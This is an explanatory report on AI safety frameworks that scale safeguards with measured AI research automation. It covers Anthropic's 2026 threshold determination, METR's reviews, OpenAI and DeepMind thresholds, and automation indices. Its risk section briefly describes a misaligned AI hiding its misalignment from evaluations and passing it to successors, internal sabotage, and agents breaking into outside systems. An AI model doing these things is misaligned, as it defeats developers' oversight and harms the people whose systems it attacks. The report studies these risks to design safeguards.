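# Graduated safeguards that scale with measured AI research automation

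## What AI research automation is and how safeguards are tied to it

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to build further AI systems. It varies in how much of the work AI does and how freely AI does it. The companies that train the most capable models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, now give AI a growing part of their own research. Each of the three has also published a safety framework, a policy on which AI capabilities require which safeguards. Such frameworks mostly set a single threshold for research automation, and a developer that crosses it takes on a full set of duties at once. Graduated safeguards instead increase security, oversight and disclosure duties as the measured degree of automation rises.

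### The work, and how much of it AI does

An AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights, which a computer adjusts during training until the model performs well. Much of a developer's research aims to find better ways to train models. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides this research into four activities: generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments (which includes writing code and gathering data), running them, and analysing the results. Suppose a researcher suspects that a model would get better at arithmetic if it were trained on harder problems earlier. Someone has to write a small trial, start it on a cluster of machines, notice if it fails, compare the result with that of the old method, and judge whether the gain justifies using the change in the next full training run, which may occupy a data centre for months. After that run,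 the developer evaluates the finished model, testing what it can do and whether it behaves dangerously, and decides whether to use or sell it.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) is a paper from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. It classifies AI research work by who executes it, who reviews it and who makes the decisions. Those decisions include choosing research questions and authorising steps that are costly or hard to undo, such as starting a large training run or loosening the oversight of AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own).

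Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists more than sixty research tasks and rates how far AI has automated each one, from 0 to 5. The table describes the six levels, AL0 to AL5, with an invented example for one task, monitoring a training run.

| Level | AI's part in the task | Watching over a training run |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | None | An engineer reads the graphs alone |
| AL1 | Marginal | The engineer asks a chatbot what an error message means |
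| AL2 | Assists | AI writes the script that plots the graphs; the engineer checks it and does the watching |
| AL3 | Collaborates | AI searches the logs and drafts a repair; the engineer decides what to try and fits it in |
| AL4 | Leads | The engineer asks for a healthy run; AI watches, diagnoses and repairs, and the engineer approves the restart |
| AL5 | Autonomous | AI finds the fault, repairs it and restarts the run, and nobody need look |

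An automation level describes a task, not a whole company. A developer may write code at AL4 and choose its research directions at AL1. Pistillo and colleagues find roughly this pattern in the public evidence, with execution the most automated and decision-making the least. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* similarly reports that the company's model Claude can match skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but falls well short of them in choosing goals. Calling a company "40 per cent automated" therefore requires deciding how to count and weight its tasks, and a rule that sets safeguards by that number depends on the same decision.

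Research acceleration is a separate quantity, defined as how many times faster AI capabilities improve than at a stated baseline rate. At 2×, two years of baseline progress happen in one year. In an illustration from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a baseline year multiplies a model's effective scale by 9 (three times the computing power, used three times as efficiently). Because progress compounds, a year at 2× multiplies it by 9 × 9, or 81. Anthropic adds that doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the rate of progress.

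Research also does not speed up in proportion to how much of it is automated. Pistillo and colleagues point to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering under which the steps that have not been sped up limit the pace of the whole. If AI did half the work instantly and people took as long as ever over the other half, the work would go twice as fast. At 90 per cent it would go ten times as fast, and at 95 per cent twenty times. These figures are ceilings for an idealised case, and Chan and colleagues note that scarce computing power and the difficulty of fitting AI into real workplaces would lower the true numbers. The pattern still matters for designing a graduated rule, because going from 90 to 95 per cent automation can add more speed than the first 50 per cent did.

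### Why automation counts as a risk

Opinion is divided on how dangerous automated AI research is, but concern about it is not a fringe view. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites a small survey by Field, Douglas and Krueger in which 14 of 25 AI researchers ranked it as a serious or primary risk. An updated draft of the FRONTIER Act, a United States federal bill, adds self-improving AI as a category of catastrophic risk, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford in *Policy can still work on short timelines* (2026). Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* treats automated research mainly as something that makes biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks worse.

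The most familiar worry is speed: AI systems improve the software that produces AI systems, the better systems improve it further, and capabilities arrive sooner than anyone has planned for. Chan and colleagues emphasise the order in which capabilities and defences arrive. Faster research does harm if dangerous abilities come before the defences against them, or if legislatures and labour markets keep adjusting at their old pace. It could also do good by bringing the defences forward. They are concerned about the balance between these effects because safety is harder to measure than capability, and so may be harder to speed up.

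Oversight may weaken at the same time. Chan and colleagues define an *oversight gap* as the difference between how much oversight the research process needs and how much it gets. Automation can widen this gap by increasing the need for oversight and reducing people's ability to provide it, since AI produces more code and experiments than people can read, and people who no longer write code lose the close knowledge that lets them spot faults. But AI agents can also be easier to oversee in some ways, because they leave extensive logs and a company can watch them continuously, which it could not decently do to its staff. Pistillo and colleagues think the gap is already widening, because reviewers who face too much output must either approve work they have not properly checked or hand the checking to more AI.

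A third danger is that a *misaligned* AI system, one that pursues goals its developer did not intend, could pass its misalignment on to a successor it helps to train. If it also helps to run the evaluations, it could hide the problem from the people who rely on them. Pistillo and colleagues call this a misalignment cycle. Each step is plausible, but the full cycle is still a hypothesis. The incidents they cite, in which AI agents tried to break into government websites and other companies' systems, are evidence that present models misbehave, but not that one model has passed misbehaviour on to another.

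Another risk is theft. Someone who steals the weights of a model that can do AI research gains something like a research department. Anthropic's policy therefore recommends that developers with such models be able to defend them even against attackers backed by a leading state. But in a May 2025 revision, Anthropic reasoned that theft was barely a concern at a lower level of automation, where AI could do the work of a junior researcher. Its concern at that level was sabotage by the AI itself inside the company. Different risks can therefore arise at different levels of automation, which is a reason to introduce the corresponding safeguards at different levels too.

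### Three kinds of rule

Most safety frameworks rest on if-then commitments, which require a developer to have certain safeguards in place if its model can do a certain dangerous thing. Anthropic (2026), in a post explaining the third version of its policy, described the approach as an answer to risks that did not yet exist when it first wrote the policy in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require developers to publish one. The condition is usually a capability threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reproduces Anthropic's definition of a threshold as "a prespecified level of AI capability" that signals more risk under existing safeguards and a need for stronger ones.

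The "if" and the "then" can be linked in more than one way. Suppose a developer, Northgate, measures each quarter what share of its research tasks is at AL4 or above. It must also have people read a share of its AI agents' work, ordinarily 1 per cent.

Under a **single threshold**, Northgate's staff continue to read 1 per cent until the measurement reaches 50, and must read 7 per cent from then on. Under a **stepped scale**, they must read 3 per cent from a measurement of 20, 5 per cent from 40, and 7 per cent from 60. Under a **continuous scale**, the percentage they must read is always one-tenth of the measurement.

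| Tasks at AL4 or above | Single threshold | Stepped scale | Continuous scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 1% | 1% | 1.2% |
| 28% | 1% | 3% | 2.8% |
| 47% | 1% | 5% | 4.7% |
| 52% | 7% | 5% | 5.2% |
| 70% | 7% | 7% | 7.0% |

If Northgate can measure automation only to within five points, the quarters measured at 47 and 52 may well have had the same level of automation, yet under the single threshold the duty is seven times as heavy at 52 as at 47. The duty then depends on a difference that the company may be unable to detect, and its managers have every reason to interpret the measurement in their favor. Under the stepped scale the duty is the same in both quarters, though a milder version of the problem would arise at 39 and 41. Under the continuous scale a five-point error changes the required reading by half a percentage point wherever it falls.

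This example illustrates the case for grading, but makes it look stronger than it is because a reading quota is easy to divide. Many safeguards aren't. A company can't half-disconnect the machine that holds its weights from the internet. A continuous scale suits sample sizes, waiting times and staff numbers, but a safeguard that is either present or absent needs a threshold, which in practice means steps. The continuous scale in the last column also has no point at which Northgate has to stop.

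### Why one line looks arbitrary

AI research automation has increased gradually, so any single threshold for applying safeguards is open to criticism as both too late and too early. By Anthropic's account, its staff wrote their own code until 2023, then copied short snippets from chatbots, then let coding agents edit whole files, and by 2026 were delegating hours of work to agents that delegate in turn to other agents. Even the quick rise in 2026, when the share of the company's research work that Claude leads went from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August, passed through every value in between. A developer just below a threshold would run nearly the same risks as one just above it, but without the safeguards. The developer just above would have to apply all of them because of a change that nobody on its staff would have noticed.

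Anthropic had already met this problem in biology, where it found its pre-set capability levels "far more ambiguous" than it had anticipated. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not establish that the risk was high. Slower laboratory studies were also inconclusive, and by the time they finished, more powerful models were available. Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards anyway. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to present to governments and rival companies, but an uncertain crossing persuaded few of them. The threshold for research automation is similarly unclear. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic declared it met in November 2026 based on what it expected from future models.

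Anthropic's experience also gives a reason to keep fixed thresholds. Anthropic wanted its thresholds partly to prompt other people to act, and even a threshold that is hard to locate gives them some signal, while a gradual scale gives none. Some of the danger may also begin abruptly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* describes a proposed "Cognitive Integrity Threshold", a level of human understanding below which oversight continues in form but is empty. If such a level exists, safeguards that grow in small steps could still be too weak when a company reaches it. The threshold is a conjecture for now, and its proposers want to test for it by periodically checking what staff understand without AI help.

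### Where the graduated idea comes from

Anthropic's policy has included elements of graduated safeguards since at least October 2024, when the company turned a threshold for autonomous capabilities into a "checkpoint," a lower step with lighter requirements. If a model reached it, stronger safeguards would no longer apply automatically, but the company would test further and speed up its preparations. In March 2025, Anthropic split its threshold for AI research in two, with one at the full automation of entry-level research work and a higher one at a dramatic acceleration of progress. In the same revision, the company remarked that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels."

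Anthropic's rewritten policy of February 2026 moved away from fixed lists of controls, which the company had come to find too rigid, and towards arguments that developers must be able to make for the safety of their systems. Some of these arguments must become more demanding as risk grows. For AI systems that a company relies on heavily and that could plausibly commit sabotage, a simple argument based on what the AI cannot do may be enough at first. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the argument will probably need to draw on monitoring, access restrictions and tests of the model's inclinations. At the threshold for automated research, the policy calls for similar measures "to a greater degree". Anthropic also set a goal of publishing a "regulatory ladder" for governments, a set of policies that scale with risk.

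The plainest statement of the idea is in version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force since July 2026. In discussing the threshold for automated research, Anthropic writes that it "may be sensible to add earlier, and/or easier-to-measure, thresholds", each with a lighter form of the same safeguards, but it did not add any. Anthropic's policy page, updated on 2 December, still lists version 3.4 as current (Anthropic, 2026).

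Outside Anthropic, people have done more to grade measurements of AI research automation than to grade the safeguards tied to them. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ranks AI systems by how many times they speed up research labour. It aims to make discussion of risk clearer and attaches no safeguards to the ranks. Chan and colleagues propose metrics for companies and governments to track, which could be used, among other uses, to calibrate regulatory thresholds to the actual pace of automation, but they give no rule for deriving safeguards from the metrics. Other authors have proposed two thresholds instead of one, which makes a short stepped scale. No developer's published policy and no law appears to contain a fully continuous scale.

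The closest existing practice to a safeguard set on a continuous scale is a waiting period. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, lists principles for legislation that include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds its own successors. Anthropic has begun with its own limit and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company may choose to lengthen the wait over time and that Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. A continuous scale could set the wait at 15 days or 40 as measured automation rose, but the newspaper doesn't mention a formula of that kind.

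## How single thresholds worked in 2026

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. By then the company had revised the threshold twice in a year, and in August it had reported that it had not yet met it. Outside evaluators thought Anthropic might have been past the threshold since July. This is probably the best evidence so far of how a single threshold for this risk works in practice.

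### Anthropic's threshold

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 8 July. Its threshold covers AI systems that could fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, first-rate research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself. For now Anthropic tests only for AI research, which probably suits the current strengths of AI and is easier to assess than the other fields. Either of two findings is enough:

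1. Anthropic's models could fully substitute for all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five.
2. Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the baseline rate, and automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.

For the second finding, the doubled rate must exceed both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. More staff, more computing power and a general rise in productivity do not count as automation. The trend must also look likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

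A doubled rate is a demanding test. In Anthropic's footnoted example, it means effective scale grows 81-fold in a year instead of the usual 9-fold. If computing power still grew threefold, the efficiency with which developers use it would have to grow 27-fold, which would normally take three years at the baseline rate of threefold a year.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, puts the required speed-up in that kind of progress at perhaps 2.5 to 3 times, and uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. In her model, discoveries take both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter about equally and computing power grows no faster than before, doubling the pace of discovery takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine. Easy ideas also run out sooner when research speeds up, so she guesses that the labour of researchers at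 a company sustaining 2× may already be worth ten times what it was. The model is very simple and she calls the result very uncertain, but if it is even roughly right, a company could change its way of working almost completely before it reached Anthropic's threshold.

Under Anthropic's July revision, AI that only offsets a slowdown in research does not meet the threshold. Suppose good ideas have become so scarce that people working without AI would now advance at half the old pace, and AI restores the old pace. AI has doubled the rate of progress compared with a world without it, but progress is no faster than before. Anthropic excluded this case because it wants the threshold to catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and here the trend might simply continue. The company, which had already adjusted the threshold in April, acknowledged that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

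That decision makes sense if the worry is speed, but it fits the other dangers of automated research less well. A company in this position could have AI doing most of its research, people struggling to check the work, and plenty of opportunities for sabotage, yet still not meet the acceleration test. It would not meet the substitution test either until AI could replace its whole research staff.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

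Anthropic's first Risk Report, published in February 2026, argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's less capable models posed a very low risk of catastrophe from research automation. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, reviewed the argument and found that it did not support the conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its model. METR thought the sample was too small and the answer options too coarse, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

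A more important objection for the design of thresholds was that the argument overlooked models that cannot replace a research team but may still make it much faster, which carries some of the same danger. METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests suggested this and nobody had publicly reported that Opus 4.6 was automating research in any important field. METR updated its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* to account for changes it expected Anthropic to make, but still found the company's case inadequate.

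Determining what caused an acceleration was just as difficult. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of the jump in capability that came with Anthropic's Mythos model, quotes the company's explanation that the gains it could identify were "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance". Anthropic had interviewed the people involved, who confirmed that they had made the advances without much help from the AI of the time. It called the interviews its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it could least substantiate in public, because the details were sensitive. It shared more with outside reviewers. The explanation may well be correct, but when a threshold depends on attribution, a judgement of this kind decides whether it has been crossed, however fast the models improve.

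Anthropic's second Risk Report appeared on 14 August and covered the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) says the company also reported that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code going into its products and that AI had made its research significantly faster. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted that Anthropic seemed less confident in the rating than before. Anthropic's best tests of research tasks had saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the top for the results to show which strong models were better.

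The public report described the acceleration as "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR had access to, was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator pointed to a speed-up of 1.97×, and thought it would have been more informative to describe this as about two than as below two.

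METR was right about that. In Anthropic's example, a year at 1.97× multiplies effective scale by about 76, compared with 81 at 2×, and no available measure of AI progress is nearly precise enough to distinguish the two. "Less than 2" was accurate, but a reader would naturally have taken it to mean that the company was some way below the threshold.

The signals stayed mixed over the following weeks. Anthropic again rated the risk as low in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September. It judged the model to be well below its human researchers and engineers, and the model's effect on the pace of research to be in line with existing trends. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, traces published estimates that rose from at least 1.5× in late September to about 1.7× in a later system card, and to about 1.9× when METR included models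 that Anthropic had not released. Some of that rise came from adding the unreleased models and so reflects what outsiders could see.

### The November determination

Anthropic discussed its safety threshold in the prospectus for its planned public share sale. The first version, filed on 26 October, warned that the company might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. Zinner reports that in an amendment on 2 November, Anthropic added that it had already noticed one only after the fact. It also wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, though it had not designated any current model as exceeding it. According to *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026), Anthropic also said in the amendment that it had no plans to let Claude design and build its successors without substantial human oversight and understanding, and that it was considering a policy update to preserve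 human control.

Three days later, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed what it called Anthropic's "early warning threshold". It was a close call, and most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed it by then. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported METR's separate estimate that, in October, Anthropic was developing AI around twice as fast as a year before. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity and had not seen the unredacted report, concluded on 6 November that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

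The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November. Anthropic did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". METR (2026), which had tested the model in September, also thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. The day after the system card came out, Anthropic filed its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Zinner reports that in this filing the company declared the threshold met and dropped the sentence saying it had designated no current model.

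The two documents are compatible. The system card covers one model, while the determination rests on Anthropic's overall rate of progress and on what it expects from future models. The policy allows this with the words "observe or expect". Counting expectations is reasonable because the research behind a model is finished before anyone can test it, so a company that waits for benchmark scores to prove a doubling will act late. But a forecast is harder for outsiders to check than a measurement. Zinner notes that the filing does not specify which future models Anthropic means, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when.

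Nobody can say exactly when Anthropic crossed its threshold. METR's earliest plausible date and the company's own determination are almost four months apart. At twice the old rate of progress, that gap covers work that would previously have taken nearly eight months.

### What crossing the line changed

The table lists the provisions in version 3.4 that are relevant to a company at the threshold. Several apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those it concludes have crossed the threshold.

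| Provision | What it asks of Anthropic | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Outside review | A full review of the Risk Report by at least one external reviewer | The report covers a highly capable model and is significantly redacted |
| Anthropic in the lead | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, with delays to development as needed | It has or will imminently have such a model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will |
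| Competitors have strong safety measures | Matching or exceeding their reduction of risk, with delays as needed | Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or soon to have one, can argue that risk is contained |
| Company plans | Ambitious security research, logs of all critical development work, systematic alignment tests, better attacks on its own safeguards | At the threshold |
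| Recommendations for the whole industry | Security against top-tier states, protection against malicious insiders, strong evidence that models lack dangerous goals | At the threshold, but Anthropic does not commit to meeting them alone |

The outside review is the firmest of these duties, but on a literal reading the November determination may not have triggered it. The review is required when a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the threshold. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed it, and based the determination on models that did not yet exist. The commitment for a company in the lead is broader and includes a model that Anthropic "will imminently develop", so it could apply sooner. Anthropic told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications".

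Even when the review duty applies, it may change less than it appears to, because METR had already reviewed the section on automated research in both 2026 Risk Reports before Anthropic declared the threshold met. The duty is still a real gain, since it makes outside review of heavily redacted reports compulsory and extends it to every section.

The commitments tied to competitors depend on whether any rival will soon have a comparable model and, if so, whether every such rival can make a strong safety argument. To judge this, Anthropic would need good information about work that rivals keep secret, and it concedes in the policy that it will often not have enough.

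The company plans are more concrete. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes them as something Anthropic commits to regardless of what competitors do, but the commitment is to pursue goals. Anthropic says its roadmap contains public goals against which it will grade itself, "not hard commitments".

Crossing the threshold did not require Anthropic to stop anything. In February, the company had dropped its earlier pledge to pause, as Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports. Anthropic also gave the news little prominence, and Zinner found no separate announcement in its newsroom or on its policy page.

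### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025 version) each set two thresholds for this risk.

| Developer | Lower line | Upper line |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "High": the model helps as much as giving every researcher an excellent mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | "Critical": a superhuman research scientist, or a generational improvement in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
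| Google DeepMind | Acceleration: developers have used the model to speed up AI development, and progress is substantially faster than in the past | Automation: the model can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost |

OpenAI's lower threshold triggers stronger security. At the upper threshold, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards, a much more severe consequence than Anthropic's. Google DeepMind also recommends tighter security at its upper threshold than at its lower one.

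The weakness of OpenAI's fivefold test is that it registers late. OpenAI calls the test a lagging indicator and pairs it with a leading one, the superhuman research scientist. If progress runs at five times the 2024 rate for three months before OpenAI counts the test as met, the company will already have made fifteen months' worth of progress at the 2024 rate. The halt would come after much of the surge it is supposed to prevent. A company could act sooner on the leading indicator, but people could easily disagree about what counts as a "superhuman research scientist".

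OpenAI's two thresholds are also far apart. A developer in Anthropic's position in November, with progress at about twice the old rate and no model able to replace its researchers, would probably be past the lower threshold and well short of the upper one. Its progress could rise from 2× to 4× the old rate without triggering any new obligations. If most of the dangerous range lies between the two thresholds, they form a stepped scale only in a weak sense.

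Google DeepMind's acceleration threshold is closer to Anthropic's. An earlier version of its framework, from February 2025, gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example of substantial acceleration. Without a number, the company decides what counts as "substantially", but the dispute over 1.97 suggests that setting a number only changes what people argue about.

Researchers disagree about whether such lines are a good idea. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies and universities in August and September 2025. The interviewees were split on whether regulators should set red lines for automated AI research, but almost all favoured measures to make companies more transparent. They tended to expect AI to progress gradually from assistant to autonomous developer, which leaves no obvious place to draw a line. The interviews show that experts had not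 agreed on a line, but they are weak evidence that no workable line can exist, because the sample is small and they took place before the events of 2026.

### How much of the trouble comes from having one line

Some of what went wrong in 2026 came from having a single threshold. The difference between 1.97 and 2 mattered only because everything Anthropic had attached to the threshold took effect at 2. If lighter duties had applied at 1.25× and 1.5×, and the heaviest at 2×, Anthropic's August figures would have put the company past the first two steps, provided it accepted that AI was the cause. Only the last step would have been in dispute. The report would also have had to state which step the company had reached, making it harder to say only "less than a factor of 2".

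The omission that METR found in February has a similar cause. When the only threshold a company has to discuss is close to full automation, showing that its model falls short of full automation looks like a complete answer. Adding a lower threshold would force the company to discuss partial acceleration. Lowering the single threshold would also do this, but all the duties would then apply while the risk was still modest, and companies would resist that.

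Steps would not have improved the measurement, though. METR said it would not have been surprised by an acceleration as low as 1.3× or as high as 3×. With steps at 1.25×, 1.5× and 2×, that range runs from just above the first step to well above the last. A company could have relied on the low end to claim that it owed only the lightest duties, and METR could not have proved it wrong. A graduated rule lowers the stakes of each dispute but may well produce more disputes.

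A graduated scale would not by itself solve the problem of attribution. If the scale were based on acceleration caused by AI, someone would have to separate AI's contribution from that of new staff, bigger computers and human insight at every step. A scale based on the share of research tasks that AI performs would avoid this problem. It would also register a company whose AI only keeps progress at its old pace, which Anthropic's acceleration test deliberately leaves out. But measuring the share of tasks has its own difficulties, and a high share does not necessarily mean fast progress.

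The definitions in a graduated scale would probably change as often as a single threshold does. Anthropic revised one threshold twice between February and July, apparently in good faith, because people kept finding cases it did not handle. A scale with four steps has more definitions to revise, and a company could weaken one of them without attracting as much attention.

Every measure that relies on finished models lags behind the research, but the lag does less harm at a low step than at a high one. If the measure runs four months late, a duty set at 1.3× still falls due before the company reaches 2×, as long as the climb from 1.3× to 2× takes more than four months. That may not have been a safe assumption in 2026. Mowshowitz notes that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15× to 1.3× for the year.

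The consequences are weak mainly because developers compete with each other, not because there is only one threshold. Anthropic says in the policy that it separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry because, if one developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. The same reasoning applies to the top step of a graduated scale, and a graduated rule made up of goals and recommendations would bind a company no more tightly than the present rule does. Grading could help at the lower steps. Keeping fuller logs, or having people check a larger sample of what AI agents do, would set a company back far less against its rivals than a pause would, so a developer could reasonably promise to do those things on its own, well before 2×.

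## Measuring how much AI research is automated

A company that must adopt stricter safeguards at 40 per cent automation than at 20 per cent needs a way to tell the two levels apart. Companies and researchers have proposed many measures. Some count how much of the work AI does, some track how fast the resulting models improve, and others test whether people still check the work and make the decisions. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University policy research centre CSET, judged the existing evidence insufficient for measuring or forecasting automated AI research, and noted that outsiders depended almost entirely on what companies chose to release. Anthropic and OpenAI published more figures in the second half of 2026, though each company chose which ones to publish.

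### Automation levels

The scale from AL0 to AL5 comes from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. Economists usually track automation with O\*NET, a catalogue of the tasks in about 1,000 American jobs, but its entries for computer researchers are so broad that almost any software work fits the first one. Epoch AI has a more detailed list of tasks for AI companies, with six categories of work. It split a task in two whenever AI would plausibly automate the two parts at very different times.

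The scale runs from no AI involvement at AL0 to full autonomy at AL5. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction, and a person makes the decisions and combines the parts. At AL4, AI completes most of the task from a high-level request, and a person supervises, corrects it when needed and approves the result.

The step from AL3 to AL4 probably matters most for safeguards, because people stop making the detailed decisions at AL4. The two levels are also hard to tell apart. If an engineer sends an AI agent three corrections in an afternoon, one rater could reasonably call that close direction (AL3) and another course correction (AL4). Epoch AI describes its ratings as quite subjective and hopes that others will find better ways to produce them.

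The levels are also ranks, not quantities, so averaging them is misleading. A company with half its tasks at AL1 and half at AL5 has the same average as a company with every task at AL3, but only the first has fully automated half its work. Reporting the share of work at or above a given level makes more sense.

Any list of tasks will also go out of date. Epoch AI gives the example of writing a memo to summarise findings, which AI systems may not need to do if they can share results another way. Future AI research might look nothing like human research, and a list based on what people do now would then miss most of it.

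### Anthropic's index

In September 2026 Anthropic applied these levels to its own research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report how much of their research AI does, how well they oversee their AI agents, and how they divide their computing power. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology news site, describes how the company produced the first of these figures:

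1. Anthropic sampled its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026 and drew from them about 15,000 tasks involved in developing models.
2. It sorted the tasks into a tree of 542 nodes. Of these, 378 are leaf categories, the finest divisions in the tree.
3. Claude researched how the company carries out the tasks and how much AI takes part.
4. A separate Claude model, acting as grader, assigned the automation levels.

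In August, 26 per cent of the work was at AL4 on the index, meaning that Claude led it. More than 90 per cent was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5.

The index has an advantage over tests and surveys because it is based on records of work that people and AI systems actually did. It also tracks several levels of automation. The share at AL3 or above is already close to its maximum, but the share at AL4 can still rise a lot, and the share at AL5 has not begun to rise. A rule could switch to the next level's share as each one nears its maximum.

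Its main weakness is the grading. In a simple random sample as large as this one (15,000 tasks), chance would shift a figure of 26 per cent by less than one point. Grading errors could shift it much further, because at least 64 per cent of the work was graded AL3, one level below AL4. If the grader rated a quarter of that work one level too low, the true share at AL4 would be 42 per cent. If it rated a quarter of the AL4 work one level too high, the true share would be about 20 per cent. Nothing suggests that the grader made errors of either size, but the definitions are loose enough to allow them.

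A separate grader keeps the model doing the research from grading its own notes. But both models are versions of Claude, so they could share a tendency to give AI too much or too little credit. Outside researchers could check this with a fairly small sample. If they rated 400 randomly chosen tasks and agreed with the grader on 80 per cent of them, they would know the true rate of agreement to within about four percentage points. Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators monitor measures like this one, and they could do this check as part of that work.

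Gaps in the records are another source of error. If two senior researchers settle the next month's priorities over lunch, the decision may never appear in Slack. People still make most decisions of that kind, so the gaps probably make the research look more automated than it is.

The share of work that AI leads also depends on how the work is counted. Suppose AI leads one task, which accounts for 60 per cent of the entries in a company's records but only 10 per cent of its researchers' hours. The company could truthfully report either number. If tasks are weighted by hours, a task also counts for less as it is automated, because people spend less time on it. A rule that tied duties to the index would have to set the weights in advance and keep them fixed for a while.

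### How fast the models improve

The share of work that AI does is a poor guide to how fast research moves, so some people measure the models instead. The most extensive outside attempt is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free.

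The central estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. METR compared how fast this number has grown since October 2025 with how fast it grew between March 2024 and October 2025. The newer rate was 1.9 times the older one, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval covers only some of the uncertainty. When METR changed how it analysed the data, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. When it included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for the lower figure. Earlier scores may have understated Anthropic's models, or those models may be less tuned to benchmarks than their rivals. The choice of which models to include matters for a graduated rule because 1.4 and 1.9 could easily fall on different steps.

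METR then guessed that AI had caused most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80 per cent, but called this substantially uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, but thought that other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025. If 80 per cent means four-fifths of the extra pace, AI added about 0.7 to the old rate of 1, and other causes added about 0.2. If only AI had changed, Anthropic would then have been improving its models at about 1.7 times the old rate. Rules based on total acceleration and on acceleration caused by AI could therefore give different results from the same data.

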